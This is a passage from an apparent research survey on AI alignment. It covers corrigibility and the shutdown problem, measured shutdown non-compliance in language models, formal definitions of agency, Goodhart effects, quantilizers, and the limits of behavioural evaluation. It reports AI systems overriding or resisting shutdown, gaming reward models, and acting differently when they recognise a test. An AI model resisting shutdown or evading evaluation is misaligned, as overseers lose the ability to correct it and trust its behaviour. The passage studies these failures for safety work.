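The disagreement is partly about what corrigibility is for. If it is meant to get the best results for the person, a system that knows better should sometimes go ahead. If it is meant to protect people from a system whose judgement may be faulty, the system's confidence that it knows better is not a good enough reason to go ahead. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs a system maximises may not capture everything people care about. In the file example, 1.75 is better than 1 only if the payoff table is right.

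Carey and Everitt offer some support for the second aim. They consider changes in the person's values and behaviour that do not undermine vigilance. A system does at least as well as shutting down under every such change if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. A system that correctly guesses what the person wants now but doesn't obey lacks this guarantee.

The desiderata also conflict. Soares and colleagues note that preserving shutdown in every successor takes time and effort that a system could have spent on its normal goal. Someone has to decide how much the system should spend, because a system told to do "whatever it takes" might use enormous resources checking again and again that it can still shut down.

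### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether shutdown is as hard a problem as these models suggest. He argues that the existing theorems don't show, without substantial further assumptions, that it is difficult to build a competent system that would stop on request when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

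Thorstad's main example is Thornley's theorem about a system that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, press the button itself or leave it alone. Under six assumptions, the system will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. Five of the assumptions are fairly standard conditions on preference and planning, such as transitivity, and Thorstad does not challenge them. The sixth is that the system does not care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, apart from the results.

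Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds in the street but still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, a shutdown request gives an AI system evidence that continuing would be harmful, and a system that cares about people's wishes would be reluctant to ignore it. To reach the catastrophic conclusion, we would also have to assume that the system is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them.

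Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which assumes that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Under that assumption, training has no effect on behaviour in new situations. He thinks this is implausible for current AI, which often generalises sensibly. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either.

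Thornley could accept much of this and still defend his project. He proposes his condition because training might fail to make a system care about what people want. The off-switch calculation also shows that a system that does care can still override a request. At q = 0.95, it would override a person who makes mistakes 10% of the time. Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show how likely a catastrophe is, but a developer can have good reason to guard against a failure without first showing that it is likely.

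Thorstad also argues that some solutions make systems less useful. Suppose a system can choose between a short run that yields 1 coin and a long run that yields 10. An ordinary system picks the long run. A system that follows Thornley's condition picks each length half the time, for an average of 5.5 coins. It would still pick the long run only half the time if that run yielded 100 coins. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained simple systems to behave this way, and the systems scored well on a measure of usefulness that compares each run with the best possible run of the same length. Thorstad points out that this measure doesn't count the coins a system gives up by choosing the short run.

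One reply is that real options rarely fix how long the system will run. If every option leaves some chance of every length, Thornley's system does not need to choose at random. It picks the option that does best when it ignores the probabilities of the lengths, and people can arrange a longer run if one would be useful. This reduces the drawback but does not remove it, because the system would still refuse to give up anything to avoid, say, a power cut that would end its run before it finished a valuable job.

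Supporters of other models can reply that the loss is not inevitable. Hudson's transformation loses nothing before the first request, if its assumptions hold, and in Garber and colleagues' example, deference involves no loss when there is a good communication channel. Thorstad's complaint is strongest against Thornley's condition and against ranked utilities in cases where people make many mistakes. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely other safeguards are to fail, which none of the theorems establish.

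Current systems usually comply with shutdown requests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 63,000 tests of seven language models, with overall non-compliance rates of 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% in three settings. The highest rate for any one model in a single setting was 11.7%. These rates come from ordinary software work, so we can't be sure from them what a more capable system would do if far more were at stake. They also don't show that the theorems apply to these models. Most of the theorems describe systems that consistently maximise something, and whether a language model does that depends partly on how we define goal-directedness.

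## Definitions of agency that agree on clear cases

Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of agency and goal-directedness. Four of them draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Each turns this idea into a calculation or an experiment, but they require different information and give different kinds of answer.

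### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a record of what a system observed and did. A device follows a rule that maps its observations directly to actions. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for achieving it. To compare them, we need a list of possible devices, a list of possible goals, a starting probability for each, and a model of the environment. If agents and devices are equally likely overall, Bayes' theorem gives

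P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any of the balloons, while a device chose each move based on its previous move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the evidence favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to a balloon, the evidence favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. In another trial, the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The evidence favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because a device was very unlikely to reach that balloon by accident.

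Whether something is classed as an agent or a device can depend on which agents are on the list. In one trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The evidence strongly favoured a device if every agent on the list had to keep the same goal throughout, but strongly favoured an agent if agents could occasionally change goals.

### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Applying this definition takes experiments, because a record of behaviour shows only what the system did in the world as it was.

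Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose we now put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and let the mouse learn this over many trials. The two figures swap, so a mouse that wants cheese starts choosing left.

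Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If we make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, it stops adapting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The procedure takes the results of all these experiments and returns a diagram that marks each agent's decisions and goals. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under several assumptions, including that agents notice the changes and always respond optimally.

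The test also excludes things that produce a result by accident. A rock may be the perfect size and shape to block the flow of water through a pipe, but it would be no different if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that a method like Orseau's, which considers only what a system actually does, may count such a rock as an agent.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score instead of a yes-or-no test. The inputs are a system's policy, its options, a model of its environment and a utility function U that describes a possible goal. The score is how much better we can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues U than by assuming that it chooses at random.

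To make predictions from a goal, we also need to know how competently the system pursues it. For each level of average utility that is possible, the method uses the policy that achieves that level while being as random as possible in other respects. This is the maximum-entropy policy, since entropy measures randomness. The score uses whichever of these policies, π*, best predicts the real policy π:

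MEG(π) = max over π* of E[Σ (ln π*(D | observations) − ln(1/n))],

where D is a choice, n is the number of options, and the average is over the choices that π makes.

Suppose there are two options, one of which is best for the goal, and a system picks it 90% of the time. The maximum-entropy policies pick the best option with some probability p, so the score is the largest value of

0.9 ln p + 0.1 ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

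This is largest when p = 0.9, which gives a score of −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats, or about 0.53 bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| How often the system picks the best option | Score in nats | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 |

We can read the score as evidence that the system is pursuing the goal rather than choosing at random. Ten independent choices at 90% would typically give 3.7 nats of evidence, or odds of about 40 to 1.

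If we don't know the goal, we can search a set of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this for a simulated agent crossing a grid beside a cliff. With one goal square, the best policy scored 37.8 for its true goal. With two, it scored only 21.4, because more policies would have succeeded and success was therefore weaker evidence. When they searched for a goal that fitted the behaviour, the scores were 34.3 and 32.1. The agent always headed for the nearest goal square, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its route better. (The search does not always find the best fit, which is why 34.3 is below 37.8.)

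### Probes of internal states

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) define a policy's goal-directedness by comparing two ways of generating it. The first method picks a random action for each state. The second generates random rewards and finds a policy that is nearly optimal for them. The policy's score is how many times more likely the second method is to produce it than the first. For example, a task with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible policies, all equally likely under the first method. If the second method produces a certain policy one time in 100,000, that policy's score is about 10.5.

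This ratio is hard to calculate directly, so they train a classifier on policies of both kinds. If the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of having come from the reward method, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They also compare policies for rewards spread over many states with policies for rewards in only a few states, which require looking further ahead.

For language models, they replaced the policy with the model's activations, the numbers a network calculates as it processes text. They trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. One version learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, and another learned from only one random token per text. A classifier trained to tell their activations apart could also sort models trained on a different set of problems, and it placed models that learned from ten tokens between these two versions.

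These results suggest that training leaves readable traces in a network, but they don't show that the traces are goals. The classifier detects how sparse the training signal was, and the link from a sparse signal to goal-directedness is an assumption. A test on a simple taxi game gives another reason for caution. Xu and Rivera took trained policies and randomly replaced some actions that kept the taxi in place with actions that moved it. They were surprised that the classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than policies trained on the game's real reward.

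### The four definitions on four systems

| System | Agent or device? | Causal test | Maximum-entropy score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that always finds the cheese | Agent | Agent | 0.69 nats per choice, the maximum | No probe exists |
| Stone | Device | Not an agent | 0 if it has no options | Nothing to read |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Agent only together with its design process | 0.69 nats per choice if it never errs | Nothing to read |
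| Language model | Depends on the lists of goals and devices | Depends on what counts as a change of policy | Depends on the outcome we choose | Detects traces of training |

The stone scores zero because we describe it as having no options. If we describe a stone on a slope as choosing between rolling up and rolling down, and give it the goal of reaching the bottom, it scores the maximum. The best reason to reject this description is that the method requires running other policies in the same environment, and nobody can run a stone that chooses to roll up. Orseau and colleagues instead exclude the stone because assuming that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the whole path.

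Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline agent because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of its behavior. Under the causal test, we imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would behave as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent.

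The definitions disagree more about trained networks. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without searching ahead. Described as a device, it is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a short description that predicts a lot, so Orseau and colleagues think there is strong reason to treat it as an agent. Kenton and colleagues would generally deny that a network is an agent once its training has stopped, because it can't adapt to new consequences of its moves, but they would count the training process as one. By their definition, a chess program that searches through the moves allowed by whatever rules we give it should count as an agent by itself.

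A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but we can tell it in a prompt that its actions now have different effects. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, several models changed their choices when the researchers changed the payoffs. We could call this a change of policy, as we would for a person, or the same policy responding to a new input. The causal test's answer depends on which description we choose.

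The maximum-entropy score has a different problem with language models. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, it gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly that text. We learn more by choosing an outcome outside the text, such as whether a file on a server survives, but a low score might then reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about behavioural measures in general and proposes combining tests of behaviour with probes. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed first measuring a model's abilities and then comparing its performance with the best it could achieve using them.

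### Mazes without cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) test the maximum-entropy definition on some odd variants of the mouse example, including one with no cheese in the maze. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is behaving optimally. They object that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

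MacDermott and colleagues had already proved a proposition that answers most of this objection. If a system's decisions have no effect on anything its utility depends on, its score is zero, and this includes a stone that wants cheese but cannot move. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in a maze where decisions have no such effect, so all behaviours there are still equally goal-directed. This is true but seems harmless, since all of them score zero. A mouse may well want cheese in a maze that contains none, but we can't tell by watching which way it turns. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as a measure of evidence and accept that a system with a low score may still have a goal.

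In another variant, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure whether the proposition applies, because the mouse's choice does affect its path. If utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, the definition still gives zero. All policies then have the same average utility, so the maximum-entropy policy at that level of utility chooses at random and predicts no better than chance. If the mouse also cared about getting there quickly, the score could be positive. The definition therefore gives an answer, but only once we specify the goal exactly.

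Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other objections are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want that piece, any cheese, or simply food. If an experiment offers only cheddar, the mouse would behave the same way under all three goals, so they get the same score. We have to vary the food to tell them apart, and there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. Two mice that choose at the same time, each taking account of the other, also create a loop that an ordinary causal diagram can't represent. Kenton and colleagues allow loops between decision rules, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that solving such games quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

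They also doubt that probes can find goals. Different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways, and a goal may depend partly on things outside the network. For instance, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a reason for caution about reading goals directly from weights, but it doesn't refute Xu and Rivera, who used activations from versions of a single model and found that their classifier worked on new data.

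### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement describes how well a system fits the model we have chosen for it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency. They start from a definition with four conditions and argue that each depends on a choice the observer must make.

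1. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. But a person using a stick might or might not include the stick, and a learning program might include a whole neural network or only its last few layers.
2. An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to qualify, and a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. If we use the causal test to decide, the answer depends on which variables we include.
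3. An agent has a goal. But every system's behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves as if 20°C were its goal. We need a further principle to say which goals are meaningful.
4. An agent adapts its behaviour to its experience. A fixed policy produces different actions for different observations, but always the same action for the same observation. Whether it adapts depends on what we count as a change.

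A system is an agent only if it meets all four conditions, so whether it is one depends on all these choices, which together make up a reference frame.

The second step is well supported, because Kenton and colleagues say the same about their own method. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse's diagram, for example, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the goal. Abel and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", which is harder to justify. Some frames lead to much better predictions than others, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between them. They describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof for later work.

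Even if they are right that agency depends on a frame, it can still be objective. A train's speed is 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and zero relative to its passengers, and both figures are objective. Similarly, once we fix the options, the environment and the goal, anyone who calculates the score of a system that picks the best option 90% of the time will get 0.37 nats. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that rescaling the utility function leaves the score unchanged.

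This reply works well when we already know which goal worries us. A developer can measure how strongly a system's behaviour is directed towards keeping its off-switch out of reach, and critics can check the calculation. It is less helpful when we want to know whether a system has any dangerous goal, because the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. They would also observe systems in realistic simulations, where we can look for harmful behaviour without first deciding what the goal is.

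### Opposite goals, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't find a system's goal by looking for the simplest one that explains its behaviour, unless we already know something about how the system pursues its goals. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function R, which describes the system's goal, and a planner p, which turns that goal into actions and includes any biases. We observe only the resulting policy, p(R).

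Suppose a diner always orders soup instead of salad.

| Explanation | Reward for soup | Reward for salad | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes soup | +1 | −1 | Picks the higher reward |
| Dislikes soup | −1 | +1 | Picks the lower reward |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Always orders soup |

All three explanations fit every order the diner will ever make. In general, we can reverse both the rewards and the planner without changing the behaviour. Simplicity doesn't help us choose between the first two, because we can turn either into the other with a short instruction to reverse the signs.

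Real people are harder to describe than this diner, and for them simplicity can favour the wrong explanation. A realistic explanation has to specify both a person's goals and the biases that keep them from achieving those goals, while an explanation like the third only has to describe the behaviour. No complete explanation can be much shorter than that description, at least in a reasonable programming language, because it must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour.

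More data would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The mistake could also have bad consequences, because an assistant that accepted the second explanation would bring the diner salad.

The maximum-entropy score has a similar ambiguity. For the goal of getting the cheese, a mouse that avoids it 90% of the time gets the same score, 0.37 nats, as one that finds it 90% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance. In effect, this adds the assumption that systems tend to succeed at their goals.

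Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, because we can't derive them from behaviour alone. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning they make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. This leaves only the first explanation of the diner. But it goes wrong when mistakes are systematic. Someone who wants to save money but always puts it off will look like someone who doesn't want to save. Researchers can instead assume a specific bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, then estimate its strength and the person's preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some normative assumptions.

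Developers of AI systems have evidence besides behaviour. They know what they rewarded during training and can inspect the network, and the theorem doesn't rule out learning about goals in these ways. But the system may not pursue what training rewarded, and interpreting a network's activations also requires assumptions, as Xu and Rivera's use of sparse training shows.

### Finding, measuring and predicting agents

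Kenton and colleagues' test is the best suited of the four to finding agents, especially inside a larger system. They apply it to a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. The test identifies the actor and the critic as two agents with different goals. A diagram that treated only the critic as an agent would have wrongly implied that the system had no incentive to influence its surroundings. However, when a person and a robot share the same goal, the test merges them into one agent.

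The maximum-entropy score is better for measurement, such as checking whether a new version of a model pursues an outcome more strongly than the last. Orseau and colleagues' method is useful for predicting what a system will do next, because it updates the probability of each goal as the system acts. When the triangle changed direction, the method could not identify which balloon the triangle was heading for until it entered a particular corridor. None of these methods is guaranteed to predict behaviour in new settings. Probes could eventually help when waiting for the behaviour would be dangerous, but so far they provide the weakest evidence.

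Orseau and colleagues' definition has the largest domain, anything with inputs and outputs, but they tested it only on small grids. The causal test applies only where we can change how the world responds and the system can detect the change. The maximum-entropy score requires a model of the environment or the ability to run other policies in it. Probes require access to a network's internals.

The causal test is the simplest to state, but MacDermott and colleagues object that its result depends on which variables we label as mechanisms. They show that it finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse and none in another, though both represent essentially the same causal facts. Orseau and colleagues' definition has more adjustable parts, including the starting probabilities of devices and goals. If we weight devices only by the length of their programs, the evidence for agency can't grow beyond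 a fixed limit. This is because a device can include a program that works out the best action for any goal, so every agent is also a device with a slightly longer description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs as well as long ones.

MacDermott and colleagues have the best claim to unification because they prove that some scores constrain others. Suppose a system's decisions can affect a server's state next week only through the server's state tomorrow. Then the system can't score higher for goals about next week than for goals about tomorrow, so if it scores 0.2 nats for tomorrow, we know without waiting a week that it scores at most 0.2 nats for next week. This makes it easier to look for long-term goals, but it doesn't show that the score is the right definition of agency.

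The definitions could all be useful to the same developer. For example, a developer who worries that a system will work around its off-switch can use the causal test to check whether the system changes its plans when the switch starts to interfere with its task. The developer can also use the maximum-entropy score to measure how consistently the system then keeps the switch from working.

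## When being correct within a limited range is good enough

A developer who uses the causal test to check one AI system doesn't need the test to be right about every thermostat and company. Engineers often rely on theories they know to be false in general, such as Newtonian mechanics, because the errors are negligible in the cases they deal with.

### Newton's formula for kinetic energy

In Newtonian mechanics, a body of mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of ½mv². In special relativity, its kinetic energy is

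mc² [1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1] ≈ ½mv² [1 + ¾(v/c)²],

where c is the speed of light and the approximation holds at speeds well below c. The Newtonian figure is therefore too low by a fraction of about ¾(v/c)².

| Speed | How far the Newtonian figure is too low |
|---|---|
| 30 km/s (the Earth in its orbit) | Less than 1 part in 100 million |
| 10% of the speed of light | 0.75% |
| 50% of the speed of light | 19% |
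| 90% of the speed of light | 69% |

An engineer who can tolerate an error of 1% can use Newton's formula up to about 35,000 km/s.

This limit comes from relativity, so nobody could calculate it before Einstein published the theory in 1905. A physicist in 1850 could report that the formula had worked for every body tested, but couldn't have used Newton's theory to find a speed at which it should fail. Alignment researchers are in a similar position. Their frameworks give sensible verdicts in the tested cases, but there is no established better theory that researchers could use to work out where those verdicts start to go wrong.

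### Four conditions for relying on a limited framework

Why is it safe to use Newton's formula for a spacecraft? Engineers can measure the craft's speed and compare it with the limit. The craft can't carry enough fuel to get anywhere near that limit. If it did go slightly too fast, the error would be small at first, and tracking stations would notice it. Controllers could then usually correct the course. These facts suggest four conditions for relying on a framework outside the cases on which people have tested it:

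- We can state the boundary of its range in terms of something measurable.
- The system stays inside that boundary.
- Errors just outside the boundary are small, or we can detect them.
- We can undo the effects of a mistake.

A framework can be safe to use without meeting all four conditions. Train builders in 1850 didn't know where Newtonian mechanics stops being accurate, but their trains stayed far inside its range. If a mistake would be permanent, however, we need good evidence that the system will stay within a range we can identify.

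CDT partly meets the condition of a measurable boundary. It agrees with its main rivals when nobody predicts or copies the agent, so in those cases we can use it without knowing which theory is right. In Newcomb's problem, CDT and EDT disagree once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. We could measure that accuracy, but the standard error of a proportion near one half is about 0.5/√n after n predictions, so we would need four million predictions to distinguish 0.5005 from 0.5 by two standard errors. If the prizes were close enough in size to raise the threshold to 0.55, 400 predictions would be enough.

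Utility indifference, which compensates a system for being shut down, is hard to keep within the range where it works. It works in the simple shutdown case, where the system can't build anything. But AI systems that write software build things all the time, and some of what they write keeps running after they stop. A developer could keep such a system in range by running its code only in a sealed test environment, but the system would lose much of its usefulness.

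In the off-switch game, requiring the system to wait for a person's approval in every case loses little just outside the range where it is the best policy. Waiting is best as long as the person's error rate is no higher than the system's own chance of being wrong. If that chance is 5% and the person errs 6% of the time, waiting is worth 8.9 and acting without approval is worth 9. By contrast, a system that accepts shutdown only until it can prevent it makes no errors before that point and fails completely after it.

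Whether we can undo a mistake often depends on how we use a framework. Suppose a developer uses the maximum-entropy score to decide which systems to monitor most closely. If the score misses a system pursuing a harmful goal, the developer can start monitoring it later. If the developer uses the same score to decide whether to publish a system's weights, a mistake is permanent, because nobody can recall copies others have downloaded.

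### How optimisation pushes a system out of range

An AI system that searches for the option with the highest score may, in effect, search for options where the score is most misleading, whereas spacecraft speeds are not chosen in a way that favors those at which Newton's formula is most misleading. Suppose the benefit of a drug at a dose of x milligrams is x − x²/100. Doctors have tried only doses of up to 5 milligrams, where the benefit is close to x, so they use the dose itself as a proxy for the benefit.

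| Dose (mg) | Benefit according to the proxy | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | −200 |

Among the tested doses, the one with the highest proxy score is also the best. But a system that maximises the proxy and can prescribe up to 200 milligrams will choose the most harmful dose in the table. Further trials between 0 and 5 milligrams would give little warning, since the proxy is never more than about 5% too high in that range.

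*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this extremal Goodhart. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Extremal Goodhart can happen because people have learned too simple a relationship, as the doctors did, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. A formula that correctly links measured wind speed to storm damage in ordinary weather will then underestimate the damage from the worst storms.

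A milder problem, regressional Goodhart, arises whenever a proxy contains noise. If you choose basketball players by height alone, they will probably be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain that we can in principle correct for this with a Bayesian estimate that accounts for the noise. The same remedy works for extremal Goodhart only if our starting probabilities already account for the ways extreme options might go wrong. That condition is hard to meet when a system has searched a huge number of options for one that looks good according to those same probabilities.

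In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal, that is, on how common very large errors are. A long tail makes the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is harmful, more likely than the weak form, in which it is only useless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises such distinctions without assuming that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, which matters for cases like the drug, where the dose determines both.

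Researchers can also measure how optimisation affects a particular kind of proxy, but the resulting laws have a limited range too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies AI systems trained against a reward model, a network that scores their answers. If longer answers are better in the data, for instance, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the trained system may then write longer answers that are no better. The paper warns that its laws may break down once systems are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. This warning is useful, but we can't yet measure that level of capability the way we can measure a speed of 35,000 km/s.

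Demski and Garrabrant call an approach robust to scale if it keeps working, or fails gracefully, as capabilities change. They suggest checking whether it would survive an increase in capabilities by imagining that the system actually maximises whatever we told it to optimise. The drug proxy fails this check. An approach can also fail when a system is weaker than expected, for example if it is safe only when the system learns human values very precisely. It can also fail when one part of a system outgrows another, for example if the planning part becomes able to fool the part that judges the results. They don't think these weaknesses rule out an approach, but anyone who uses it needs strong reasons to think the system is at the right scale.

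### Quantilizers

One way to keep an optimiser near the tested cases is to limit how hard it optimises. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how often people would take each one. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses one at random in proportion to its original probability.

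This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If no action has a negative cost, then

expected cost of quantilizing ≤ (expected cost of the trusted distribution)/q.

Suppose the trusted distribution has an expected cost of 0.001, and the worst possible outcome has a cost of 1.

| Fraction kept (q) | Limit on expected cost |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 |
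| 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 10 |

The quantilizer's guarantee is still useful at q = 0.01 but useless at q = 0.0001, where its bound on the cost is above 1, because we already knew that the cost could not exceed 1. In the worst case, all the harmful actions are among those with the highest scores. If one action in a thousand is catastrophic and these score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses a catastrophe 10% of the time, while an ordinary maximiser always does.

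The guarantee doesn't require us to know which actions are harmful. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal disease, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A maximiser with a badly specified goal might choose this plan, but a quantilizer probably won't, because people hardly ever propose plans like it.

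Optimising less hard can sacrifice little. If the actions' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, choosing from the top 10% gives an average of 95, and choosing from the top 1% gives 99.5. The narrower choice gains 4.5 points but raises the limit on expected cost tenfold. But if the task needs an action that people would take only one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most one time in 10,000. Taylor shows that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same kind of cost guarantee, so no other rule can avoid this trade-off while keeping the guarantee.

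Quantilizing limits harm less well when a system chooses repeatedly. Suppose a plan does harm only if the system makes ten particular choices in a row. A system that quantilizes afresh each time with q = 0.1 can make each choice up to ten times as likely, and the whole sequence up to ten billion times as likely. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where trusted distributions come from and how we would estimate their expected harm. They worry that developers will keep reducing q because performance keeps improving, until the system suddenly fails.

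Researchers disagree about whether a quantilizer would build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI suggests that it could avoid doing so if the trusted distribution makes such delegation very unusual. Demski and Garrabrant reply in effect that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method in the systems it builds. The answer depends on whose actions the distribution represents. Few doctors would respond to a medical problem by building a powerful optimiser, but many AI engineers would, so a quantilizer that imitates engineers has much less protection against building one.

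### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

A system's past behaviour may still help us predict what it will do outside the range. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the system acts on a model of causes and effects, that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment, and that the system chooses whatever it expects to maximise a known measure of success. They then derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after a specified change in the environment.

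In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of the patients had a certain blood pressure. Treatment A worked for all of them, and B worked for half. Among the other patients, each treatment worked a third of the time. Developers now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all that blood pressure. We might expect the system to choose A.

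The training data don't establish this, because they contain nothing about how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if a drug changed their blood pressure. The system might believe that B would work for all of them and A for none. It would then expect A to succeed 40% of the time and B to succeed 20% + 60% = 80% of the time. Or it might believe the reverse, which would give 100% for A and 20% for B. Both beliefs fit everything the system has done and everything that has happened to its patients. We can infer only that it rates A's advantage between −0.4 and 0.8.

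If more patients had already had that blood pressure, we could make a firm prediction. Let p be their share of the training data, and suppose the treatments' success rates among them were still 100% and 50%. The smallest possible advantage of A is then

p − [0.5p + (1 − p)] = 1.5p − 1,

which is above zero if p is more than two-thirds. Observing the system in several environments can also narrow the possibilities, as can knowing something about the causes of the outcome.

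Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. For each treatment, the following table gives the smallest advantage the system could believe it has, or a lower limit on that value. We can rule out one treatment only if the figure for the other is above zero.

| What observers know or assume | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| The system's model matches the training data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The model's probabilities are off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
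| The system pursues a related goal, which it counts as met in at least 90% of successful cases | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of new patients have that blood pressure, but nobody knows why | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something affecting blood pressure will change, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

The bottom row illustrates a general theorem. If observers know only which part of the environment will change, and not how, they cannot rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have recorded. This makes the measurable boundary more important. A developer may be able to make a prediction about a new hospital if they know that its patients all take a certain drug, but not if they know only that the hospital is different.

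### Systems that can recognise a test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, assumes much less about the system and reaches a more pessimistic result. He assumes that evaluators observe behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that the system may respond to signs that it is being evaluated, and that at least two hypotheses about the system imply the same behaviour in every evaluated situation but different behaviour elsewhere. Any result of a test confined to those situations is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so no analysis of the results can favour one of them.

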